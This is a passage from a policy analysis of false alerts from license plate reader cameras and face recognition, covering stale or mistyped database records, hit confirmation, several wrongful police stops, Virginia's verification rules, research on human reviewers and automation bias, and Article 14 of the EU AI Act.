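TMJ4's *Brookfield police chief defends officers' high-risk traffic stop based on Flock alert* reports the chief's statement that his officers had not stopped the wrong vehicle, since they stopped the one in the alert. He was right, and Milwaukee police accepted the blame. FOX6 News' *Flock system mix-up, Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person* reports that the department called it a personnel issue and not a Flock issue, because staff had failed to remove the alert.

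The explanation is accurate but incomplete. Milwaukee police could return the car without cancelling the alert, so they depended on someone remembering to do both. They had no reason to keep looking for the car once they had impounded it. The UCJIS slides allow an NCIC entry for a vehicle used in a felony only if its whereabouts are unknown, which excludes a car in police custody. But Milwaukee's alert seems to have been the department's own entry in Flock's system, which the national rules don't cover.

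Police could prevent a repeat in at least two simple ways. They could use a release form that staff can't complete until they have cancelled every alert for the car. Or they could adopt the LAPD's three-day expiry for manual entries, under which Newell's alert would have lapsed while her car was still impounded. The expiry also works when staff forget the form, but a detective still looking for a murder suspect's car would have to keep renewing the entry.

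Twelve members of Milwaukee's council asked that alerts be removed promptly and that a person verify any alert before it contributes to a high-risk stop. The mayor later announced changes to the city's use of Flock. The changes described in Urban Milwaukee's *Council Says Mayor's Flock Changes Don't Settle Debate* mostly concern who may search the data and for which crimes. They also include independent audits every six months, which could uncover stale alerts if the auditors look for them. But six months is a long time for a driver in the position of Newell, who told CBS 58, "I had to get pulled over to get out of the system."

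Brian Hofer, who in 2018 was driving a rental car that was still on the hot list after being recovered, had even less chance than Newell to get the record corrected. Newell knew that police had once wanted her car, but a renter has no reason to ask whether a car was ever stolen, so the rental company or the police have to check. A company that gets a stolen car back could wait for written confirmation that the record has been removed before renting the car out again.

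### Records that were wrong from the start

In 2026 police near Denver repeatedly stopped Kyle Dausman, whose truck had no connection with a crime, because his plate was attached to somebody else's arrest warrant. The cameras had read the plate correctly, but a clerk in Gilpin County, Colorado, had confused it with a similar one while entering the warrant, according to Landes in *Database Error Leaves Colorado Driver Facing Repeated Police Stops*.

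A second person comparing the entry with the warrant papers would probably have seen the difference. Looking up the plate in the registration files would also have helped, because it would have returned Dausman's name instead of the suspect's. A mismatch like that is a good reason to recheck the plate number, although it doesn't prove an error, since suspects often drive other people's cars.

Police in Cherry Hills Village, where Dausman lives, realised after two stops that he was innocent and suppressed their own alerts for his truck. They could not correct the state database, so officers elsewhere in Colorado still received the alerts. According to Wilkins in *Man Trapped in Dystopian Nightmare Thanks to AI Surveillance Cameras*, when Dausman asked the Gilpin County court for help, officials said he would have to give them the suspect's name, but no law enforcement agency would tell him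 the name because the case was still active.

The court presumably wanted the name to find the warrant, but it had issued the warrant itself, and the plate number or a record number should have been enough. Keeping a suspect's name from a stranger is sensible, but police officers are allowed to know it and could have contacted the court on Dausman's behalf. As a general rule, the first department to establish that a record is wrong should report it to the entering agency, with the record number, and keep checking until a new query no longer returns the error. An innocent driver can't do this, because drivers don't have access to the record or the people who maintain it.

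A 76-year-old woman in Colorado had a similar problem. The headline of Guessing Headlights' *Colorado Grandma Keeps Getting Pulled Over* blames cameras that can't tell a zero from the letter O, but the body of the article attributes her stops to a one-character error tied to a police database. If the body is right, better cameras wouldn't help her.

In July 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded Joel Feder, a car reviewer who was test-driving a Range Rover, after an alert that the vehicle was stolen. Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, reported that a camera had wrongly marked it as stolen. That could mean that the camera misread the plate or that it correctly read a plate someone had entered in the database by mistake, and accounts of the case disagree about which happened. Feder's case is good evidence of a false alert,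 but establishing the cause would require the camera's photograph, the text that the software produced and the record that it matched.

Even a careful check at entry won't catch a false theft report, because the checker compares the record with that report. Rental cars are especially prone to this problem. The UCJIS slides list an unreturned rental car as one of the grounds for an entry, so a dispute over a rental can turn into a theft record. The rental company Hertz reported some of its customers to the police as car thieves and settled with customers in 2022. The police have a complaint from the car's real owner and usually can't see the company's payment records or its parking lots. Before entering the car as stolen, they could require the company to confirm that it has checked both, and to name an employee who will report the car's return at any hour.

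Warrants can also be wrong at the source. The ACLU of Colorado took up the case of a Boulder man whom police arrested during a traffic stop on a warrant for failing to pay a ticket, though he had paid it months before. After the group wrote to the Boulder County sheriff about possible clerical or computer errors, the sheriff's office investigated and improved its database.

Alabama requires an agency to cancel a warrant's entry in the national database, NCIC, immediately when the warrant becomes invalid, and to ask court personnel during validation whether each warrant is still active (Mitchell, 2025). But court staff may wrongly confirm that a warrant is active if the court's computer has failed to register a payment or a judge's decision. Someone then has to check the receipt or the judge's order. Software that mishandles one payment will probably mishandle others of the same kind, so a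 single wrongful arrest is reason enough to search the whole database for similar warrants.

### Getting a correction to every copy

A correction in the original database doesn't immediately reach the cameras, because most plate readers compare plates with a downloaded copy. The police in Wauwatosa, another suburb of Milwaukee, use two such copies. According to their procedure, set out in *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR) Systems* (Wex and Wood, 2026), Flock's hot lists update at midnight and every four hours after that, while the lists for Axon's in-car cameras update twice a day.

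If the updates are evenly spaced, a cleared record stays on Flock's copy for up to four hours (two on average) and on Axon's for up to twelve (six on average). Someone who collects a recovered car from the police could pass a Flock camera without an alert and then trigger one from an Axon camera in a police car an hour later. Any delay between the national database and the state's copy would add to these times.

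A live query checks the current database, which avoids the delay. Querying it for every passing car would be a heavy load, since Oakland's cameras alone made about 20 reads a second in 2025. But they produced only one alert every 29 seconds on average, so software could run a live query after each match and send the alert only if the record still exists. It could also compare the state, make and vehicle type.

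Wauwatosa leaves this step to people. Wex and Wood say that officers should check a Flock alert against the NCIC, which is sensible but depends on officers having time. Neither kind of live query would have helped Newell or Dausman, because a live query helps only when someone has already corrected the record at the source, and their records were still active there.

Entries that officers type in by hand are a separate problem. Suppose a detective adds a stolen car to the department's own list to get alerts sooner. When the agency that entered the national record clears it, the detective's entry remains, because nothing connects the two. The detective's entry should include the number of the national record, so that software can delete the entry when the national record is cleared. In Wauwatosa, each manual entry must give a reason and the action officers should take, and the investigating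 officer who made it must deactivate it "as soon as practical". Making one person responsible is better than leaving it to a whole department, but the procedure sets no expiry date in case that person is on leave, changes jobs or forgets.

Updates to a shared list can also undo a local correction. If Cherry Hills Village had just deleted Dausman's plate from its copy of the state list, the next download would have put it back. Suppressing the alert was the better choice, but it protected him only in that small town.

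### A "verified, do not stop" note

While an entering agency is fixing a record, police could attach a note reading "verified, do not stop" to alerts from that record. The first department to establish that Dausman was innocent would write the note, and every other department would receive it with the alert. An officer in the next county would then know that colleagues had already checked the truck and found that the warrant was for someone else.

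The NCIC offers a partial precedent in its identity theft file, which helps officers distinguish a victim from a person using the victim's name. A note for plates would need a similar shared file, or a state official with authority to add it to any record. If only the entering agency could add the note, it would not help in a case like Dausman's, where that agency had failed to act.

The note has to be limited to one vehicle and one record, so that if someone steals Dausman's truck next month, the new theft record still produces a normal alert. It should also leave the warrant in place, because Gilpin County may have good reason to look for the actual suspect. For a mix-up between states, like the one in Aurora, the note would cover the blue Dodge but not the yellow motorcycle with the same plate number.

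A wrong note could protect a fugitive, and a dishonest officer could write one for a friend. The department should record who wrote each note, what evidence they checked and which supervisor approved it. The note should also expire, perhaps after 30 days, and the entering agency should get a reminder well before then. If the record is still wrong when the note is about to expire, a state official should correct or suspend it, since the agency responsible will have had about a month to do so.

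## Checking an alert before anyone is stopped

Even a department that keeps excellent records will get some wrong alerts, because cameras misread plates and other agencies forget to clear cars from the database. Police can make five checks between the alert and the stop, which is the last easy chance to catch these errors. It makes sense to start with the quickest, since an alert that fails one check doesn't need the others.

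| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the alert's text with the photograph and with the plate on the car | Misreads | Any wrong record for that exact plate | Seconds |
| Compare the state, vehicle type, make and colour with the record | Incomplete match rules, and some misreads and mistyped entries | Stale records | Seconds, if the alert displays the record |
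| Query the live database | Records that the entering agency has cleared but the camera's list still contains | Records that nobody has cleared | About a minute |
| Ask the entering agency to confirm the record (hit confirmation) | Stale records and some false ones | Errors in the agency's own files | Up to ten minutes for an urgent request |
| Look for independent evidence | False reports and misinterpretation | Depends on the evidence | Minutes to days |

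The times for the first three checks and the last are rough estimates. The ten minutes is an FBI limit.

In the first check, the officer has to compare the text of the alert, character by character, with the plate on the car, because that text is what matched the hot list. It is easy to compare the photograph with the car instead, as the officer in Aurora did.

The second check also needs care, because a database query covers only the plate and state that somebody types. In Frisco, Texas, in July 2023, police ran the plate of a family from Arkansas and entered AZ, for Arizona, instead of AR. No plate reader was involved. Police then stopped the family as suspected car thieves, according to Blaze Media's *Bodycam video shows Texas police pulling over family at gunpoint*. AP's *Family mistakenly held at gunpoint by Texas police* quotes the mother of a 13-year-old boy as saying that two officers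 aimed guns at him while his hands were up. One way to catch such a mistake is for the officer to describe the car and its plate over the radio before the dispatcher reads out the record, because an officer who hears the record first may see what it describes rather than what is there.

Police in Los Angeles need the third check to find out why a plate is on the list. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General notes that an alert does not immediately show the reason. Officers have to look it up on the police car's computer to learn whether they are behind a stolen car or a missing person.

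Independent evidence comes from a source other than the camera or the record. For a stolen car, the simplest source is often the owner, whose phone number should be in the theft report. A call may reveal that the owner got the car back a week ago. A vehicle that merely fits a description is a much weaker case. In Lexington, Kentucky, a driver told police that a dark Ram 2500 pickup had been involved in a road-rage incident, and police used Flock to look for it. They picked the wrong truck, and armed officers surrounded the wrong house at 4 a.m., according to Hughes (2026), in *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case*. Because police were searching for dark Ram 2500s, a truck's match to that description can't count as further evidence against its owner.

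### Hit confirmation

In hit confirmation, police ask the agency that entered a record whether it is still valid and whether the person or vehicle they have found is the one it describes. The FBI's operating manual for the NCIC requires this before police arrest a wanted person or seize stolen property based on a record. The agency has ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour to answer a routine one. A request is urgent if, for example, the record is the only reason for detaining someone. The agency can answer yes or no, or say how much longer it needs, so police may not have a decision after ten minutes.

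The FBI requires confirmation before an arrest or a seizure, but not before a stop. Police can order a family out of a car at gunpoint, ask for confirmation while the family waits on the roadside, and still comply. In Brookfield, Wisconsin, officers called Milwaukee police only after stopping Amber Newell's car with guns drawn, FOX6 News reported. If they had called while following the car, they would presumably have learned before the stop that it was no longer wanted.

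The time limits also apply only to records in the national database, and cameras can flag cars for reasons unrelated to it. In DeKalb County, Georgia, police pulled a driver over twice in September 2026 after Flock cameras wrongly flagged her new car for insurance violations, according to the Institute for Justice. A department that allows stops based on other lists needs its own version of the rule. For instance, it could require an officer who adds a plate to a shared list to give a phone number that somebody answers at any hour. If nobody answers, the alert alone shouldn't justify a stop.

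Hit confirmation works only if the person answering the request opens the case file. A clerk who only looks up the same database entry will confirm the record even if it is out of date. In Kyle Dausman's case, a Gilpin County clerk who pulled the warrant from the file could have seen that the license plate on it was not Dausman's.

Dispatchers can reduce the time spent waiting for confirmation by first looking at the photograph and rejecting misreads. Roseville, California, received 1,427 alerts in two years, of which 1,011 were misreads. At ten minutes each, asking for confirmation of every alert would have meant 238 hours of waiting. Asking only about the other 416 would have taken at most 69 hours, or less than six minutes a day.

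### Gunnison, Colorado

In September 2026, a police officer in the small town of Gunnison, Colorado, checked an alert twice, got a clear answer both times and stopped the car anyway. Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) reconstructs the stop from the police report and body camera video.

Shortly after midnight on 27 September, Kimberly Yadon was driving her daughter and her daughter's friend, both 15, home from a homecoming bonfire. An officer received a Flock alert on his work phone about a stolen vehicle whose plate differed from Yadon's by one character. He wrote in his report that, in a blurry night-time image, he had read the plate's third character as a K, which matched the car he saw.

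He asked dispatch to run the plate, and dispatch found no record of a stolen car. He asked dispatch to try the letter O instead of a zero, with the same result. He kept following Yadon along the highway, with two sheriff's deputies behind him, and decided to make a high-risk stop.

Yadon was terrified and pulled into a ditch. The officer drew his handgun and ordered the passengers out one at a time, then recognised the daughter from his work at her school and lowered the gun. "This will probably be the wrong vehicle," he told the deputies. He still patted down the boy, but not Yadon or her daughter. The boy and the daughter are Black and Yadon is white, and both women question whether race was a factor in the stop. A deputy then mentioned that he had run the same query and also found no record. After Yadon drove away, dispatch told the officer that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer.

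Any of the first three checks would have been enough to call off this stop. The plate on the car did not match the plate in the alert, the plate in the alert belonged to a trailer, and the database had no record of a theft. It is less certain whether the camera or the officer made the original mistake. Focal News calls the error a misread, which would mean that the software got a character of Yadon's plate wrong. But the camera could also have read the trailer's plate correctly, and the officer could have mistaken Yadon's plate for the one in a blurry photograph. The officer wrote that he did not see a trailer. The department would have to look at the photograph to know which explanation is right.

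The officer's second query tried O for 0, which was reasonable because people and cameras both confuse them. But he seems to have treated the two clear results as failed attempts to find a record that he was sure existed. He had probably given dispatch the plate he saw on the car, since the text of the alert would have returned the trailer. A better second query would have been the text of the alert, exactly as written. When the alert and the car seem to have different plates, dispatch should run both.

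This partly shows that a check needs the power to cancel the action. The officer already had that power and could have turned round at any point, but he apparently lacked a rule about what to do with a negative answer. The rule could be that if dispatch finds no record for the plate on the car, nobody stops the car because of the alert.

A negative answer can be wrong because the dispatcher mistyped the plate or because the alert came from a local list that the dispatcher's query doesn't cover. The officer can check for both errors by repeating the plate and asking which list produced the alert, while keeping the car in view. If nobody can then find a record, the officer should let the car go. Police will occasionally lose a stolen car this way, but without this rule they can stop any car whose plate resembles a wanted one.

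Who checks the alert also matters. The Gunnison alert went straight to the phone of the officer who would make the stop, and he was already following a suspect by the time dispatch answered. In Roseville, dispatchers check the alert before officers look for the car, so officers never receive an alert that dispatch has rejected. The deputy's remark suggests another safeguard: anyone who gets a contrary result should announce it on the radio immediately. The deputy may have had his result before the stop, but he didn't share it until guns had been drawn.

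The department apologised and stopped responding to Flock alerts. Twelve days before the police stop, the county commissioners had voted to end the Flock contract covering both the county and the police, but the police were still using the cameras.

### Sherwood, Arkansas

Police in Sherwood, Arkansas, handcuffed two people before hearing back on a license plate check, though they accepted the negative result when it came. Carscoops reports that on 11 February 2026 an officer stopped an SUV near a pair of Flock cameras, ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed him. A second officer then drew his gun and ordered the driver's partner out, and the police handcuffed her in front of the children in the car. As they walked her to the back of the car, a dispatcher radioed the code for a plate with no record in the NCIC.

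The first officer asked, "Are you sure?" He soon worked out that the SUV's plate ended in X and the stolen one ended in Y, and he explained this to the driver. The police released both adults.

It is unclear why nobody noticed the last letter before the stop, though it may have been hard to see from a moving police car. But the dispatcher's answer arrived only moments after the second set of handcuffs went on, so waiting for it would probably have delayed the officers by a few minutes at most. Because they made the stop while the check was still running, they lost most of the benefit of checking. The Gunnison officer had waited for his answer and then disregarded it. To prevent both stops, a rule would have had to require officers to wait for the result and not to make the stop if it was "no record".

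### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

In October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a 16-year-old at gunpoint after someone had correctly cancelled the alert about him. The alert came from Omnilert's software, which looks for guns in video from school security cameras. On the evening of 20 October, it flagged the student, who had been holding a crumpled bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School.

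According to the principal's letter to families, the school system's safety department reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal, who apparently had not realised it had been cancelled, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who asked the local precinct for support. Officers arrived, searched the student and found no weapon.

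The human review worked, but it made no difference to the student because the principal had also received the alert and could set off a police response without going through the reviewers. The school superintendent said afterwards that the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert for people to look at. That is a fair description of the software and the review, but it leaves out the last step, which is making sure that everyone who might still act on the alert knows it was cancelled.

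One solution is to send alerts only to the reviewers, who pass on the ones they can't rule out. Roseville's dispatchers work this way. But when the alert is for a suspected gun in a school, there is a real argument for telling the principal at once, because people could die during a minute's delay if the gun is real. If the principal is told before the review, the school system would have to send any cancellation to everyone who got the alert and require each of them to acknowledge it. The police dispatcher should also ask the reviewers whether the alert still stands before sending officers. The school system could test this with a drill, by cancelling a practice alert and checking a minute later how many recipients know it was cancelled.

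Plate-reader alerts pose the same problem once several police cars are on their way. A cancellation is much easier to deliver while the officers are still driving than during a stop like the one in Aurora, where an officer could hardly hear the radio over the shouting.

### "Attempt to verify" and "verify"

LAPD policy states that personnel "shall attempt to verify records obtained prior to conducting an investigative stop", according to the LAPD Office of the Inspector General. Because this requires only an attempt, the officer in Gunnison, who tried twice to verify the alert, would have complied. The quoted sentence includes no instruction for what to do if the attempt fails or the answer is no.

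The wording is softer because officers can't always get through to a dispatcher and because, as the inspector general points out, some errors are outside their control, such as a record that another agency has been slow to clear. If an officer looked up one of the 161 cars that turned out not to be stolen, the computer may well have shown it as stolen. A strict duty to establish the truth would be unfair to that officer. But a department can require officers to complete specific checks without holding them responsible for errors that those checks can't catch.

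Virginia's 2025 plate-reader law is stricter. Under it, the Virginia State Police (2025) adopted a policy that requires officers to confirm that a vehicle's plate or identifying characteristics match the information in the database that produced the alert. NOVA Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Policy*, which covers the campus police of Northern Virginia Community College, requires officers either to confirm the match or to develop independent reasonable suspicion for the stop.

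Legislators in Virginia had considered the weaker wording a year earlier. LegiScan's *VA SB503* (2024) would have required an officer to "attempt to visually verify" that the plate in the system's image matched the vehicle, and a match alone would not have been reasonable suspicion. A House bill with the same wording, *HB775*, passed the House in February 2024 and then stalled in a Senate committee, according to FastDemocracy's *License plate reader systems; use by law-enforcement agencies, civil penalty* (2024).

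Under the Virginia policies, the stops in Gunnison and Sherwood would have been violations unless the officers had some other ground for suspicion. The plates didn't match, and an attempt is not enough. The policies would do less about other kinds of error:

- Officers may confirm the plate "or" the identifying characteristics. An officer in a case like Aurora's could argue that the plate number matched and that this was enough, even though the record was for a motorcycle from another state.
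- The comparison is between the alert and the "corresponding hot list notification". If the record is stale, the two will agree. Both policies only encourage officers to verify the alert by radio.
- Independent reasonable suspicion could come from something minor. An officer who sees a broken tail light has a lawful reason to stop the car, and might then treat the driver as a car thief on the basis of an alert that nobody has checked.

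Legislators could fix the first problem by changing "or" to "and" and by listing the state and vehicle type among the things to compare. For the second, they could require a query of the live database before any stop, and hit confirmation before a high-risk stop wherever officers can safely keep the car in view. For the third, they would need a rule that an unchecked alert may not influence how officers carry out a stop they make for another reason.

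Someone must also be able to find out afterwards whether officers did the checks. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* defines an audit trail that includes all records of queries and responses in the plate-reader system. A radio question to a dispatcher would probably appear in the dispatch log instead, so an auditor would need both. If the log shows that the dispatcher answered after the stop began, the officer didn't wait for the answer. Both policies also require officers to report, under the state's law on stop data, every stop based on an alert. If those reports identify the alert as the reason for the stop, Virginia should be able to count such stops, which Los Angeles can't do.

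### Does checking let suspects escape?

The main objection to strict verification is that suspects will get away while police are checking. This objection has some force, because in ten minutes a car travels five miles at 30 miles an hour and ten miles on a highway. The driver may reach a garage, or notice the police car and speed off.

The objection is weak for the quick checks. A fixed camera sends its alert after the car has passed, and officers have to go and find it, so someone can compare the plate and query the database while they drive. In Gunnison, the officer followed Yadon long enough to get two answers from dispatch and never lost her.

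Hit confirmation takes longer, but officers can often follow the car and watch it while they wait. The NoCo Herald's *Greeley police take driver of vehicle reported stolen into custody* (2026) reports that police in Greeley, Colorado, used plate alerts and a drone to track a car reported stolen in Commerce City, and that officers, state troopers and parole officers then stopped it on a highway. This approach also has drawbacks. In an earlier case described by the City of Greeley, a car fled from a traffic stop, and officers tracked it to a house and surrounded the people who had gone inside. They then needed warrants and a SWAT team, and the city told neighbours to shelter in place.

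In Whitewater, Wisconsin, officers confirmed that a license plate was still listed as stolen before they stopped the driver in October 2025. The driver admitted taking the plate from another vehicle, according to the Whitewater Police Department's list of significant Flock cases.

Police selected these examples because they went well, so the examples don't show how often a followed car gets away. The Los Angeles audit has the same weakness. It lists nine pursuits that began with alerts, all of which ended with suspects in custody. But the auditors reviewed video and reports only for stops that led to arrests, so they could easily have missed a driver who escaped.

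Of the Los Angeles alerts where the plate matched and officers recorded whether the car was stolen, about 32% were false. Suppose police had 100 alerts like these and planned to stop every car. If they waited for confirmation and the entering agencies answered correctly, they would avoid stopping 32 innocent drivers. If they lost one in ten of the 68 stolen cars while waiting, about seven would get away, at least until they passed another camera. Waiting seems worthwhile if those 32 drivers would otherwise be stopped at gunpoint, but less clearly so if the stops would be brief and polite conversations. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, which a department could replace with a real one by recording each time officers lose a car while they wait.

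Following someone can also do harm. Yadon said it felt as if the officer had followed her for reasons unrelated to a crime, and being followed by a police car on a dark highway is frightening. Officers should keep their distance where they can. A drone is less conspicuous, but using one increases surveillance of people who may have done nothing wrong.

The objection does not apply to a parked car. Hughes (2026) reports in *Bad Flock Info Leads Police To Tow Wrong Car* that police in Richmond, Virginia, came to Roslyn Crump's home at 2 a.m. to tow her car because of wrong information from Flock, and that the towing company then wrecked it. An officer could have watched the car until morning if necessary. Virginia's verification duty might not have helped her, because it covers stops, and towing an empty car is arguably not a stop. A better rule would require verification before police stop,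 search, tow or arrest.

The strongest case for acting early is an emergency, such as an alert for a car carrying an abducted child. Even then, officers have time to read the plate and compare the vehicle with the record, and stopping the wrong car would waste time that the child may not have. They might reasonably skip the ten-minute wait if they have grounds to think the child is in immediate danger. A warning that a suspect may be armed, by contrast, is a good reason to call for backup and keep a distance, both of which leave time to phone the entering agency.

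## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Checking an alert helps only if the reviewer would notice an error. People who work with automated systems often miss errors, even when they are careful and know the system can be wrong.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough for evidence against it. It can lead to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow a wrong alert despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

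Police officers also trust automated matches too much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research on live face recognition in London, where officers judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they really were.

The problem probably gets worse as cameras improve and errors become rarer, because reviewers get less practice in finding them. If one alert in 500 is wrong and a dispatcher checks 20 a day, the dispatcher will see an error about once every five working weeks. Someone who approved every alert without looking would still be right 99.8% of the time. In Roseville, by contrast, most alerts were misreads, so dispatchers had good reason to look closely.

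The system also shapes the question that reviewers answer. Someone who receives two photographs from a face recognition system has to decide whether they show the same person, not whether that person committed a crime. A dispatcher who compares a plate with an alert can correctly confirm that they match and still approve a stale record. The software can even shape the question a witness answers, if police build a photo lineup around a face that it picked. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk than to other considerations. People seem to make this shift without realising it.

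### An experiment with 801 reviewers

The best recent evidence on reviewers comes from *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026), which reports an experiment sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. The experiment tested whether people without training in comparing faces could catch the mistakes of four commercial face recognition algorithms.

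A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the algorithm reports as matches. The researchers used passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people to find the thresholds that gave each algorithm false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. They sorted the false matches into three bands between these thresholds. From each band they chose the three pairs with the highest scores, which should be the hardest for a person to tell apart.

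Each of the 801 volunteers saw 12 pairs from one algorithm on a tablet. Nine pairs showed different people, three from each band, and three showed the same person on different days. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different". Volunteers had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's score or verdict.

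| Band of false matches | False match rates at the band's two thresholds | False matches that reviewers accepted | False matches that reviewers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 90% |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% |

Even untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest errors. Results from Edakoth and colleagues show that the detection rate fell from about 91% in the lower band to 79% in the higher band, so the share of errors missed more than doubled. In their discussion, they write that the detection rate itself fell by more than half, which doesn't match these figures.

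The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. A reviewer who called every pair "different" would catch all the errors and be useless, so the researchers calculated a measure of sensitivity that takes both kinds of answer into account:

*d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)*

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a reviewer who guesses has a *d′* of zero. In the lower band, *d′* was 0.44 − (−1.37) = 1.81. In the higher band it was 1.24, so the reviewers did find those faces harder to tell apart.

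Reviewers also caught some algorithms' errors more often than others', although the algorithms were about equally accurate on their own. The published sensitivity figures imply that in the higher band, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% from the worst. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors. That is sensible, but each of these percentages comes from just three pairs of faces. About 200 people judged each set, so the results are precise for those pairs but a poor guide to how reviewers would do on the algorithm's other mistakes. Even the overall figure for the higher band comes from only nine different pairs.

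Police work differs from the experiment in ways that could make reviewers less accurate. Street cameras take poorer pictures, and officers often know that the software has reported a match. False matches were also common in the experiment, since three-quarters of the pairs showed different people. The experiment therefore measured how well people can compare faces, but not automation bias or how reviewers perform when false matches are rare. But the researchers chose hard pairs, and they expect trained examiners to do better.

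### Does a stricter threshold still help?

A stricter threshold leaves fewer errors, but they are harder for people to catch. A looser threshold would let through the same hard errors as well as easier ones, so this is not an argument against strict thresholds.

A camera that compared 10,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 1,000 faces would make 10 million comparisons, nearly all between different people. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it would produce 10,000 false matches: 9,000 in the lower band, 900 in the medium band, 90 in the higher band and ten that score higher still. If reviewers accepted false matches at the rates found in the experiment, they would accept 765 in the lower band, 90 in the medium band and 19 in the higher band. The experiment included no pairs above the highest threshold, so the table is based on the assumption that reviewers accept all ten of those.

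| False match rate at the threshold | False matches before review | False matches that reviewers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 884 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 119 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 29 |

With the stricter threshold, reviewers accept 29% of false matches instead of 9%, but the number they accept falls from 884 to 29. A stricter threshold reduces that number as long as it cuts false matches by a larger factor than it raises the share that reviewers accept.

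This could fail if reviewers relax because they see fewer errors. If a department raised its threshold enough to cut false matches from 1,000 to 500, and its reviewers then accepted 25% of them instead of 12%, 125 errors would get through, up from 119. A tenfold reduction would prevent this, because only 100 false matches would remain even if reviewers accepted them all.

Review still leaves many errors when wanted people are rare. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the algorithm matches all of them at the strictest setting, reviewers who accept two-thirds of true matches would pass on about seven, along with the 29 false matches. Four in five of the alerts that reached officers would be wrong. The two-thirds figure comes from unusually difficult cases, so real reviewers might accept more of the ten, but even if they accepted all of them, about three in four alerts would be wrong.

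A stricter threshold can also make the system miss wanted people. In the experiment, the algorithms missed at most 1% of true matches at every setting, but that was with good photographs. A police force should measure the miss rate on images from its own cameras before choosing a threshold.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance and other official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

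Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each decision. Officials with discretion often use it badly. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number of people in jail. No policy in the survey defines "meaningful".

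By this argument, if people can't reliably catch errors, a rule that makes them try can lend a flawed system legitimacy without fixing it. Legislators may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Milwaukee police similarly called the forgotten alert for Amber Newell's car a personnel issue.

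Green would keep people in the process but require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to review and approve this justification before the agency starts using the algorithm. If an algorithm needs so many corrections that nobody trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms seems too broad for some enforcement systems. A judge can't check whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a dispatcher can see from a photograph whether a plate has a 7 or a 2. In Roseville, none of the misreads led to a stop. Edakoth and colleagues found that untrained people can catch most false face matches. Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the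 volunteers in the face experiment couldn't see the algorithm's verdict, while much of Green's evidence is about people who could. The officers in London may have been as good at comparing faces as the volunteers and still trusted the system too much.

Even a reviewer who read every plate correctly would have approved the 161 false alerts in Los Angeles, because the records were wrong. City officials who rely on this kind of review may feel little pressure to fix the records.

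More recent work on oversight calls for testing more often than it reports tests. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in drug development, treats human review as a control and calls for direct evaluation of its timing, effectiveness and failures. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects instead that oversight centres on the official who uses the system and neglects whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. At a traffic stop, that person may be the only one present who knows that the police returned the car last week.

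### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
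- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system or bring it to a safe stop.

The article lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. The duty on automation bias looks especially weak, because Green reports that the bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask a provider for test results showing that they can.

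Article 14 has an additional rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database with face recognition to find out who someone is. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses, shows that remote biometric identification excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as those that compare a traveller's face with their passport.

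The two-person rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the uses in which a wrong match is most likely to lead to arrest or deportation. The exception applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so a police force has to check its own country's law.

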